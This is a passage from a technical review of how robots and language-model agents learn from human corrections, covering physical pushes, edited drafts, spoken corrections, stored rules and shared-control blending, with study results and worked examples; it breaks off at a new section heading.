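A positive weight makes the robot increase a feature. If the robot updates every weight, it will carry the mug lower but also tilt it, and the owner will have to push again to correct the tilt. If it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, it learns about height without learning to tilt the mug.

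In a simulation where the person wanted the mug to go around the laptop, a robot that learned the weights followed the right path by itself after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path after each push needed more corrections and more effort from the person, because each push fixed only part of the path.

### One feature at a time

Updating only the feature that changed most assumes that each push is meant to change one thing, though a later push can change another. The rule needs features on comparable scales, so Losey and colleagues normalised theirs. If the robot measured tilt in degrees and height in metres, an accidental tilt of five degrees would count as a larger change than a deliberate drop of 20 centimetres. Even with good scaling, the rule picks the wrong feature whenever the accidental change is larger than the intended one.

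Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules with a simulated person who wanted the mug closer to the table. When the person's pushes were perfect, the rules gave the same result. They then added noise that tended to pull the mug towards the person's body. The person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and in 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The robot that updated every weight had learned that closeness to the person mattered, and the person had to use some of the later pushes to undo that.

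Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm carrying a cup. In the first task, the robot's only mistake was to carry the cup too high. In the second, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants knew which rule the robot was using.

With two mistakes to fix, the one-at-a-time rule produced weights closer to the correct ones. With one mistake, it did better at preserving the cup's angle, which had been right from the start, but learned the correct height less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. The two rules did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed, or in how well the arm's actual movement matched the objective overall.

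Losey and colleagues suspect that the one-at-a-time rule helps more as the teaching gets more complicated. Their robot had only three features, all easy for a person to see, so the study doesn't show what would happen with dozens.

### Pushes that only make sense together

Under both rules, the robot interprets each push separately, which can go wrong when a person can't fix everything in one movement. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* gives the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first in the right direction squeezes the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. From the first push alone, the robot could conclude that the person doesn't mind if the groceries are crushed.

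The researchers' method considers the pushes as a series. For each candidate objective θ, it calculates a total, D, by adding up how good the trajectory was after every push, with less weight on earlier ones, and subtracting the person's effort. It then compares D with D\*, the best total that anyone could have achieved under that objective with the same number of pushes:

probability of these pushes if the objective is θ ≈ exp(D − D\*)

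The comparison matters because any series of pushes on single arms would have squeezed the bag a little. The squeeze lowers both D\* and D, so it counts only slightly against an objective that protects the groceries.

Nine people taught the two arms one of three possible objectives, which the researchers had chosen and explained. The method identified the right one 82% of the time. Interpreting each push separately was right 31% of the time, about as often as guessing, and looking only at the final trajectory was right 53% of the time. In an easier simulated task with a single robot, the final trajectory was almost as informative as the whole series of corrections, because people could correct nearly everything by the end. The method has to calculate D\* in advance for each candidate objective, which is easiest when there are only a few.

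Programmers also make changes that look wrong until they are finished. Renaming a function breaks every file that calls it until the programmer updates those files. An agent that learned from the first edit alone might learn that broken tests are acceptable. Unlike in the grocery bag example, though, the finished code can usually satisfy all the programmer's wishes at once, so waiting for the final version may be enough, as it was with the single robot.

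### When the robot has no feature for the wish

Suppose the robot has a feature for height but none for tilt. The owner twists the mug upright and happens to lower it. Under every method described so far, the robot would infer that the owner wants the mug lower, since that is the only explanation it can represent.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add a measure of how well the known features explain a push. They compare the force the person applied, u, with u\*, the smallest force that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

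confidence = k / 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)

Here k is the number of dimensions of the force, and λ is the penalty on effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a mug, so the two forces are nearly equal and the confidence is high. The confidence is low for a twist that slightly lowers the mug, because twisting is a very inefficient way to lower it.

The researchers then use recorded pushes whose purpose they knew to help turn the confidence into a number p between 0 and 1. It is roughly the probability that a known feature explains the push. The update becomes:

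new θ = old θ + α × p × ΔΦ

In the mug example, the push reduced the weight on height by 0.2. The reduction would be 0.18 if p were 0.9, and only 0.02 if p were 0.1.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who corrected the height or angle of a cup. In half the tasks, the robot had no feature for what the person was correcting. In those tasks, a robot that used the confidence measure followed the intended objective significantly more closely than one that trusted every push. In the other half, the two robots did equally well. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes when the robot used the confidence measure.

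The cautious robot still had no feature for whether the cup was upright. The method limits the damage from a correction the robot can't interpret, but someone has to supply the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working closely with a person could stop and ask when its confidence is low.

The measure can also assign high confidence to a wrong conclusion. In a related experiment, people guided the arm through whole demonstrations that kept the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. Some of their paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they were trying to avoid the laptop. The opposite error occurred when people demonstrated how to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, as most people would. The robot's feature was the distance from the table added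 up over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration would have dropped the cup to table level immediately. The robot therefore treated sensible demonstrations as poor ones and needed several to identify the objective.

### What the moment of the push adds

The start of a correction can help identify its purpose before the person has finished. Wang and colleagues studied 3,585 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into holes of matching colours. They wanted to know whether the timing of a correction helps a system infer which position the person is aiming for.

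A person is more likely to step in when the robot's movement makes no sense for the hole they have in mind. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated how likely the person would be to correct the robot at that moment for each possible target. They combined this estimate with evidence from where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it.

Adding the timing improved the estimate when the system had seen only the start of a correction, as long as the analysis left out corrections made in the last tenth of the robot's path. With those included, using timing and location together gave a worse estimate than location alone. People often waited until the end to step in, when the gripper was near the target and its location was informative enough. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the hole.

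The benefit is therefore greatest for a robot that has to respond while someone is still moving it. A coding agent normally receives an edit after the programmer has finished, so it would benefit less.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When someone pulls a robot's arm away from a laptop, they also pull it away from anything near the laptop, such as a cup, so the robot may learn to avoid the cup too. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person moves the objects instead. The robot replays the same movement while the person rearranges the objects until the movement is acceptable. Because the arm's path stays the same, only the moved object can explain the improvement.

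Their system, FERRET, extends an earlier method in which a person teaches the robot a new feature by moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. FERRET therefore also offers a way to supply the kind of feature missing from the experiments by Bobu and colleagues.

Ngui and colleagues tested several versions of the system on a scene where the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When the examples were arm movements, every version learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the examples consisted of moving the laptop away, one version, which was given the gripper's position relative to each object, learned approximately the right rule. Versions that had to work out these relationships themselves learned to avoid too wide an area.

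The more flexible versions did better at learning a conditional rule: avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. They needed extra examples showing that the path didn't matter when the cup was closed. The researchers produced all the examples themselves, so we don't know whether ordinary users would find it natural to correct a robot this way. Rearranging the furniture also can't express some preferences, those that concern only the robot's own movement, such as its speed.

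A programmer could do something similar by running the same clean-up command on a copy of the repository in which the deployment script no longer reads the configuration directory. If they accept the deletion there but reject it in the original, the reason must be that the original script reads that directory. This is an analogy, as Ngui and colleagues tested only simulated robot tasks.

### Inferring a preference from an edited draft

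When a user edits an agent's draft, the agent can see the text before and after the edit but has to infer the preference behind it, much as a robot has to infer what a push was meant to change. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem PRELUDE. Its method, CIPHER, leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. After each substantial edit, the model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". The system stores the description with a numerical representation of the document. When a new document arrives, the system retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past documents, and the model combines them into an instruction for the next draft.

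CIPHER was tested on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user had different preferences for each type of document, and CIPHER was not told which type it was handling. For example, the user wanted news articles summarized as playful stories for young children and Wikipedia pages as brief notes in bullet points. The table shows the total number of tokens the user had to insert, delete or replace.

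| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, using the five most similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two-thirds for emails. These results depended on which network measured the similarity between documents. With a different network, the editing total rose to 35,811 for summaries but fell to 8,391 for emails, which brought the email reduction to 73%.

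Inferring a single preference for every kind of summary increased editing by 20% compared with learning nothing. A user who wants bullet points for Wikipedia notes does not want them in a children's story. CIPHER avoided the worst of this problem, but its descriptions of users' preferences were still often wrong. For summaries, the description it used was closest to the correct one of the five sets of preferences only 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

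Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, change the model's parameters instead. They point out that a learner can interpret the same edit in three ways:

- The edited version is an example to copy.
- The edited version is better than the original.
- The size of the edit is a cost to reduce.

The first interpretation works well if users fix everything. If they fix only the worst problems, the learner also copies the problems they left. The second interpretation assumes only that the edit was an improvement. It is closer to the robot's update rule, which shifts the weights in the direction of the push without assuming that the person pushed far enough.

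Misra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails edited by another language model, which simulated a user. In one version of the data, the simulated user edited each draft to fit all its preferences. In the other, it applied only some of them each time. The trained models then wrote 200 new drafts for a user who applied all its preferences. The table shows how much editing these drafts needed, as a proportion of their length.

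| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edit as an example | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edit as an improvement | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Treating edits as examples lost nearly all its benefit when the edits to summaries were partial. Treating edits as improvements was less sensitive to partial editing, but with full edits to summaries it did worse than no training. This may be partly because models trained that way tended to repeat themselves, although the researchers cut off the repetitions before measuring.

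The last row of the table shows a system that keeps all three trained models and gradually favours whichever one the user edits least. In its worst column, it fell 0.159 short of the best method. Every other method had a larger worst shortfall, though training on both interpretations together was close at 0.161. Misra and colleagues did not test training on the third interpretation, which treats edit size as a cost.

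### What real people do to a draft

The users in both of these experiments were language models with fixed lists of preferences. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) ran a simplified version with 30 people and with simulated users. Each person revised ten summaries by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for either children watching television or busy managers. In one condition, the system kept a running list of preferences inferred from the edits. In another, it showed the model the last five pairs of original and edited summaries. In a third, it learned nothing from the edits.

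With simulated users, both learning methods improved after a single edit and then levelled off. With real people, only the running list brought a significant improvement between the first summary and the last. That condition had eight people, and all of them seemed to have cut sentences without rewriting much. Gröner and Chiou saw signs of fatigue and were reluctant to conclude the method was better. People who are tired of editing change less of the draft, so a measure based on how much they edit can't distinguish fatigue from success.

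People's revised summaries for children were also much shorter than the simulated users', averaging 88 tokens rather than 157. One of the preferences the model inferred was that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries did not get shorter. The note did not include the lengths of the original and edited versions, so the model had no length to aim for. The notes also contained little about which parts people had removed or why.

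Participants rated how suitable each summary was before revising it. These ratings had a correlation of only −0.32 with the amount of editing that followed, so light editing is weak evidence that a user liked the draft. Gröner and Chiou excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, either for working too fast or for leaving the first summary unchanged, but they report that looser criteria did not significantly change the conclusions.

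### Too much or too little from one edit

The single preference that made summaries worse was an over-generalisation, and the note about shortening that had no effect was an under-generalisation. Both can follow from one edit to code. Suppose the agent tidying the repository deletes three old files from the configuration directory. The programmer restores one of them, nightly.conf, because the deployment system will need it that evening. While the file is open, they also fix its indentation. Several lessons fit this edit:

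| Lesson | What happens next time |
|---|---|
| Keep nightly.conf | Too narrow. The agent deletes weekly.conf, which the deployment system reads on Sundays. |
| Keep configuration files that the deployment system reads | The agent keeps both files and removes the unused ones. |
| Never delete a configuration file | Too broad. The directory fills up with files that nobody needs. |
| Fix the indentation of configuration files | Unintended. The agent reformats files the programmer never mentioned. |

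The robot's one-at-a-time rule would be a poor way to choose between them because it relies on the largest change being the intended one. In code, the size of a change is a weak guide to its importance. A programmer might fix a serious bug by changing one character and reformat 40 lines in the same edit.

The robot also has a fixed list of features, which limits what it can learn from a correction. A language model has no such list, so something else has to take its place. CIPHER uses a written description, which can express a wish that no designer foresaw and which the user can read and correct. When developers train a model on edits, as Misra and colleagues did, the network's internal representations replace the list. They are just as flexible as a written description, but a user can't inspect them or delete a mistaken one.

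This flexibility removes the warning that Bobu and colleagues relied on, which was their robot detecting that none of its features explained a push. A language model can nearly always write a plausible explanation for an edit. A developer could test the explanation by having the model redo the original work with only the inferred preference as guidance, then comparing the result with the user's version. None of these three studies of edited drafts ran this test.

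Such a test would reject "fix the indentation", because following that lesson wouldn't restore the file. It would not reject "never delete a configuration file" if the model also restored the other two deleted files and the programmer had not bothered to. It also couldn't distinguish "keep nightly.conf" from the correct lesson if nightly.conf was the only one of the three files the deployment system reads. The robot that mistook avoiding a person for avoiding a laptop had the same difficulty, since both explanations fitted the path it had seen. The agent would need to see another case, where the explanations lead to different corrections, or the programmer would have to tell it why the file matters.

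## Does correcting in words make the meaning clearer?

When a programmer restores nightly.conf and adds "the deployment system reads this," the explanation rules out most of the lessons an agent could draw from the edit alone. It also applies to weekly.conf, but still lets the agent delete configuration files that nothing reads. A robot can't use an explanation like this until its designers connect the words to movement. Researchers have made that connection in four places: the user's controls, the robot's next instruction, its training data, and a store of rules for later tasks.

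### What the words change in a robot

A joystick with two axes can direct only two kinds of movement at a time, but a robot's gripper can move and turn in six ways. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) describes LILAC, a system in which the user's words determine what the joystick controls. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", the joystick moves the gripper to the book and then towards the shelf. If the book arrives crooked, the user can say "tilt down a little bit", and the joystick then adjusts the tilt. Twelve people finished significantly more tasks with LILAC than with a version that accepted only the opening instruction.

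LILAC doesn't learn from these corrections, and each one lasts only until the user cancels or replaces it. The system uses only the latest utterance, so it can't interpret "undo that" or "no, the other way". Words such as "rotate" were also ambiguous, because some users meant a rotation from their own viewpoint and others from the robot's.

The robot in *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) has two policies. About every four seconds, the high-level policy uses camera images to choose a short instruction, such as "pick up the sponge". The low-level policy turns that instruction into movement. A person can say "stop" and then give a different instruction, which goes straight to the low-level policy. The system saves the person's words with the images from that moment and the two seconds before it. Later training teaches the high-level policy to give the same instruction in similar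 situations, while the low-level policy stays unchanged. Shi and colleagues compare this to HG-DAgger, with sentences in place of steering movements.

They tested a two-armed robot on three long tasks, with 20 attempts for each measurement. People with no background in robotics gave the corrections. The table shows how many percentage points the corrections added to the robot's success rate, which varied between the stages of each task.

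| Task | While a person was correcting it | Working alone after training |
|---|---|---|
| Packing three items into a bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Making a bag of trail mix | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

After training, the robot gave itself corrections it had rarely used before, such as opening the gripper wider before trying again. But its success rate was far from perfect even when a person chose the words. Shi and colleagues conclude that the low-level policy is now the main limit, because a clear instruction doesn't help if the robot can't carry it out.

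In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a person stops the robot and types what it should have done. The system, called OLAF, then uses GPT-4 to choose a small adjustment that fits the correction, such as a movement to the left. It adds this adjustment to each of the robot's last few actions before the stop and retrains the policy on the result. OLAF therefore replaces those actions with corrected ones, while Sirius discards them and EIL teaches the robot to avoid them.

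The researchers tried this with no correction in words, with a short correction ("move closer to the cup") and with a detailed one that gave a direction. These are the average success rates over four simulated tasks:

| How the robot learned from its stopped attempts | Success |
|---|---|
| Copied its own actions unchanged | 46.0% |
| GPT-4 adjusted them, with no words from the person | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 adjusted them, using a short correction | 57.4% |
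| GPT-4 adjusted them, using a detailed correction | 63.8% |

More than half of the total gain came without any words. The stop showed which actions to change, and GPT-4 could often work out a better one from the positions of the robot and the objects. Short corrections added only two points, perhaps because they mostly repeated what GPT-4 could already infer. When the person could also take over, the benefit depended on what OLAF was compared with. On two tasks with a real robot arm, OLAF succeeded in 73.5% and 70.6% of attempts, compared with 35.3% and 52.9% for a policy that copied the recordings with their mistakes. In simulation, combining OLAF with Sirius raised average success only from 87.4% to 88.3%, partly because Sirius gives little weight to the actions that OLAF changes.

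*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, a system that keeps corrections for later tasks. If a robot picks up scissors before opening the drawer they belong in, a person might tell it to open the drawer first. A language model then revises the plan and stores a general lesson, such as that the robot can hold only one thing at a time. For a new task, DROC looks for lessons from tasks that are similar in meaning and then compares the objects' appearance, because a grip that works on a drawer with a knob may not work on one with a horizontal handle.

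In new tasks that tested whether the robot had learned users' preferences, it needed an average of 0.5 corrections, compared with 1 for a version that stored only the finished plans. In tasks that tested whether it had learned facts about the scene, such as a shelf being full, it needed 0.5 instead of 1.5. These tests were small, with three trials of each task. In separate tests of individual movements, three of the authors gave the corrections.

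### A takeover with a reason

In OopsieRecover, the person takes over, shows a better way to continue, describes what was wrong and names the type of correction. The system leaves the robot's VLA unchanged and turns the corrections of each type into a short program that influences the robot's later choices. Bahety and colleagues call this abduction, meaning a search for a simple explanation of what the person did.

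A vision-language model, which can process both images and text, first identifies the objects or parts that matter. Other software represents each one as a set of points in space and tracks it through the recording. From these movements and the person's words, the model writes a formula:

cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 when it doesn't. The correction term measures how badly the robot is breaking the rule. The task term, weighted by λ, discourages the robot from abandoning its job to obey the rule, as the lander did when it avoided every intervention by never landing.

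Suppose the mug's owner takes over twice, each time saying "keep the mug away from the laptop". The model might propose a gate that is 1 whenever the robot is holding the mug. Its correction term might be 20 minus the mug's distance from the laptop in centimetres, or 0 if the mug is farther away than that. The score is the product of the two. Just before the first takeover, the scores are 4, 9 and 14, and before the second they are 7, 10 and 13. The system takes the lowest, 4, as the threshold above which it will step in.

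It then checks the proposal against all the recorded corrections of the same type:

- The average score must be higher before each takeover than during it. Here the averages beforehand are 9 and 10. If the owner's own movements averaged 2 and 3, the proposal passes. When the robot continues after the takeover, its average must also be lower than it was beforehand.
- The score must go above the threshold at some point before each takeover.

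A rival explanation, "keep the mug low", would fail if the owner had lifted the mug higher on either occasion. When a proposal fails, the model revises the gate, the correction term or both and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. If every attempt fails, the system keeps the last one.

The threshold is the lowest score from those same moments, so almost any proposal will pass the threshold check if its gate was open before every takeover. The comparison of averages therefore has to reject most of the bad explanations.

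When the robot encounters a new scene, the vision-language model finds the corresponding objects. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system gets several possible movements from the VLA, predicts where each would move the objects, and chooses the one with the lowest cost.

Bahety and colleagues tested OopsieRecover in simulation on three kitchen tasks, with five to eight corrections per task and 50 attempts per method. They compared it with a version of HG-DAgger that retrained the VLA on the same corrections. Retraining helped when the robot started from the scene where the person had corrected it, but not when the objects had moved or the kitchen was new. OopsieRecover was significantly better than the other methods in both harder conditions. In one experiment on placing a mug, it succeeded in 84% of 25 test scenes after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger succeeded in 28% after about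 three times as many.

On a real robot, three to six corrections per task raised OopsieRecover's average task progress, the share of a task's stages that the robot completed, to 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. Bahety and colleagues do not say whether the next-best method was the unmodified VLA or the HG-DAgger version, the only two alternatives in the real-world tests. When the objects had moved within a familiar scene, OopsieRecover's lead over the unmodified VLA was not statistically significant.

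They also used a single correction to teach the robot not to hit a coffee machine's steam handle. A researcher steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the system detected the danger and avoided a collision each time. This test does not show how often the rule would interfere when nothing was wrong, which could well happen with a threshold set at the lowest recorded score.

The rules can express only spatial conditions, such as "keep the mug upright." They could not express "be careful when the mug is full" if the robot couldn't see inside. In simulation, the system predicted movements with the simulator's own physics, so its predictions were more accurate than a real robot's would be. A rule can also pass every check and still be wrong, because two explanations may fit all the recorded corrections.

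### When the user changes the request

A language agent doesn't have to translate words into movement, and most corrections already reach it as messages. Agents still often fail to act on them properly. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests this on 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map or managing an online shop. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request so that it lacked a necessary detail, contained a mistake or included an extra condition. It also wrote a follow-up message that fixed the problem, and the agent received this message partway through the task. The researchers checked each message by hand.

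Six models from 2025 took the test. The strongest was Claude Opus 4.5 itself, which achieved these success rates:

| The follow-up message | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a detail | 13% | 55% |
| Corrects a mistake | 2% | 54% |
| Withdraws a condition | 30% | 52% |

Mistral Large 3 reached only about 18% to 22% with the messages. No model received the complete request at the start, so the results do not show how many failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the tasks. Newer models would probably do better.

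An agent can understand a correction without carrying it out. In one example, a user asked for a comparison of walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then said that the trip would start from a place called Randyland. One agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong route. Similarly, a coding agent told to "leave the configuration directory alone" after deleting part of it needs to restore the deleted files as well as stop deleting more.

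### Complaints that do not state the wish

A correction in words can also be as ambiguous as a push. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 messages from the SWE-chat collection in which programmers corrected or clarified an agent's work. In 135 (76%) of the 178 messages that pointed out a problem, the programmer did not say what they wanted instead. A language model helped classify the messages.

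LiveAsset tries to recover the unstated wish behind each correction by comparing the agent's work before and after it. It then writes down what the user wants, why, and any relevant facts. In one example, an agent writes a script for a hair styler review. The user first asks it to explain how the product helps on busy mornings. The next draft does so but adds "I save 10 min", and the user objects because they have never timed it. An agent that learned only from the latest message might drop the whole passage about mornings. LiveAsset keeps the first requirement and adds that personal claims must come from the user's actual experience.

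Before the agent replies in a later task, another model call checks its work against the requirements that seem relevant. If something is missing, the agent receives a list of what to fix and what to leave as it is. In a test of 40 runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the check passed four results that still failed a requirement.

When Liu and colleagues removed the written reasons but kept the requirements, the facts and the checking, the share of requirements that the agents met fell by 3.4 to 13.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. This is the most direct evidence here that a reason helps an agent apply a correction, although LiveAsset wrote the reasons itself and sometimes had to infer them.

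These experiments used only simulated users. They had access to each task's marking criteria and raised unmet ones as corrections, usually one or a few at a time. Real users may forget a requirement, change their minds without noticing, or give up before mentioning everything.

### Where the correction is kept

A correction can stay in the conversation, go into a separate memory or change the model's weights. Keeping the conversation preserves everything the user said, but Zha and colleagues point out that newer messages can eventually push old corrections out of the text a model can read at once.

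A separate memory solves that problem, but it doesn't ensure that the agent obeys. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 142 cases from real coding sessions in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction. They used some to write 19 new tasks with 29 preferences to check, and the rest to build the agents' memories. The table shows how many of the preferences the agents followed, averaged over six models.

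| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with conditions and automatic checks | 70.1% |

Choosing the relevant rules for the agent made almost no difference, so finding them was not the main problem. Some agents repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. The TellOnce system therefore turns corrections into rules with a stated scope and, where possible, a check that can block an action or request a revision. If a rule's meaning remains unclear, TellOnce does not use it. New instructions from the user take precedence over old rules, and TellOnce drops a requirement only when the user explicitly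 withdraws it.

Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of storage when testing LiveAsset. In the table, "same task" is the average share of requirements met when agents repeated tasks from three benchmarks. "Changed task" is the score on another benchmark, PAST-Bench, where the new tasks were related but different. All scores are out of 100.

| What the agent had | Same task, GPT-6 Luna | Same task, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Changed task, GPT-6 Luna | Changed task, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
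|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 19 | 27 | 64 | 60 |
| The full earlier conversation | 82 | 82 | 93 | 96 |
| Mem0 | 71 | 66 | 90 | 82 |
| TellOnce | 78 | 86 | 75 | 80 |
| LiveAsset | 93 | 95 | 96 | 87 |

Using the full conversation worked better than Mem0 throughout, and on changed tasks with DeepSeek it beat every other method. Summaries can lose important details. But the simulated users sent only about two to four follow-up messages per task on average, far less text than a programmer produces in months of work. TellOnce also did much better in its own team's experiments than in these. Each team's system came first in its own tests, so it is unclear which of the two is better.

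Rules from corrections are also limited because, as *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) points out, they exist only after something has gone wrong. The agent would have to delete the configuration directory, or at least try to, before it had a rule against doing so.

Neither TellOnce nor LiveAsset changes the model's weights, so the evidence on retraining comes from robots. In the OLAF paper, Liu and colleagues argue that retraining gives a correction its context. "Move to the left" is bad advice when the target is on the right, but a policy trained on the corrected action can learn to connect that action with what the camera showed at the time. A retrained policy also responds in under a tenth of a second, whereas asking a language model at each step took one to five seconds, a delay that matters much less for a coding agent.

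OLAF learned from 100 attempts per simulated task. Bahety and colleagues gave their own version five to eight corrections, and it generally did worse than HG-DAgger and much worse than OopsieRecover, because the model often chose inaccurate movements. With so few corrections, a stored rule generalised better than retraining, even when both methods used the person's words. Cursor retrains its Composer agent on users' responses, but a reward can record that the user was dissatisfied about a deleted file without recording that the deployment system needed it.

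If the team later switches to a deployment system that doesn't read the configuration directory, the programmer can delete a written rule but can't remove just that one lesson from the model's weights.

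## What happens when a person and a machine control the same task together?

In shared autonomy, the person and the machine both contribute to each movement, whereas in most of the methods described so far, only one of them is in control at a time. Someone with limited use of their hands might steer a robot arm towards a mug with a joystick while the robot turns the gripper to fit the handle. The person keeps indicating which mug they want throughout the task, so the robot isn't necessarily learning to work alone.

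*Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio et al., 2026) traces shared control to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Robots in space could not work reliably by themselves, and signal delays made it impractical for people on Earth to steer every movement.

### Mixing two commands

The simplest way to combine two commands is to average them. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, write this as

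robot's action = (1 − α) × U + α × P

where U is the person's command, P is the command that the robot's own policy would give, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the person steers alone, and at 1 the robot does. If the person pushes forwards at 10 centimetres a second, the robot wants to go left at the same speed, and α is 0.3, the arm moves forwards at 7 and left at 3.

Robots often set α according to how confident they are about the person's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated this confidence as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the object the robot predicts the person wants and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If D is 50 centimetres, the confidence is 0.2 at 40 centimetres and 0.8 at 10.

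They tested two ways of using this number with eight students, who steered a robot by moving their own arms and had to make it grasp the farther of two objects. In the timid mode, the robot helped more as its confidence increased but never took over completely. In the aggressive mode, it took control once its confidence passed a minimum. In half the tasks the robot headed for the correct object, and in the other half for whichever object was closest, which at first was the wrong one.

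Tasks took 30.1 seconds longer on average when the robot had the wrong goal. On hard tasks with the correct goal, everyone was faster in the aggressive mode. But the aggressive mode was so slow when the goal was wrong that it took 19.4 seconds longer than the timid mode over all the tasks. After seeing the robot make a mistake, participants said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from the robot's movement whether it was right.

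### When the average is worse than either command

The average of two good commands can be bad. Suppose a laptop 30 centimetres wide lies between the mug and its destination. The owner steers along a path 20 centimetres to the left of the laptop's centre, and the robot plans a path 20 centimetres to the right. Both paths are safe, but with α at 0.5 the sideways movements cancel and the mug passes over the middle of the keyboard. Any α between 0.125 and 0.875 takes it over some part of the laptop. Below that range the robot hardly helps, and above it the robot overrules an owner who was already steering safely.

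Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, proves that averaging generally does not give the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the person when either the person or the robot has more than one good option. Trautman's alternative considers several safe routes and favours one close to where the person is heading, which here would be the left-hand path. The paper reports no experiments.

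*Assistron* (Song, Fu et al., 2026) tested a related method on a robot arm controlled by a VLA that produces each movement by gradually refining random noise. The person's joystick command steers this refinement, rather than being averaged with the finished movement, so the result stays close to movements the VLA is likely to produce. When people used the system to put a toy grape in a drawer, the arm took significantly shorter paths than with averaging. Song and colleagues found that averaging could become ineffective when several movements were possible and the VLA produced one that conflicted with the person's command.

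### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that waits until it is confident about the goal may wait a long time. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which people used a joystick to guide a robot's fork to a bite of food on a plate. With the blending method, the robot took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help, and it helped only 31% of the time. Yet participants said the most useful help was turning the fork and bringing it near the plate, which the robot could have done without knowing which bite they wanted.

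Their own method chooses a movement by considering every possible goal:

expected cost of movement a = Σ p(g) × Q(a, g)

Here p(g) is the probability that the person's goal is g, and Q(a, g) is the total remaining cost of reaching g if the robot makes movement a now. The robot picks the movement with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose a red mug stands on the left of a shelf and a blue one on the right. These are the remaining costs after each movement:

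| Movement | If the person wants red | If the person wants blue |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 7 |
| Forwards | 4 | 4 |
| Right | 7 | 3 |

When the two mugs are equally likely, moving left or right has an expected cost of 5 and moving forwards has a cost of 4, so the robot helps by moving forwards. It turns left only when the probability of the red mug rises above 75%.

The method is called hindsight optimisation because it evaluates each action as if the robot will learn the true goal at the next step. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the person is always steering, which keeps providing information.

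They also estimated the goal only from the person's commands. If the robot used the arm's actual path, it could guess that the person wanted the red mug, move the arm towards it, and then treat that movement as evidence that the guess was right.

In both the feeding task and a simpler grasping task, people finished faster and used the joystick less with this method than with blending. They preferred it for feeding but had no significant preference between the two for grasping. The method evaluates the combined effect of both commands, so it can avoid Trautman's collision if its cost function includes obstacles, though the one Javdani and colleagues used did not.

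### Learning to stay close to the person's command

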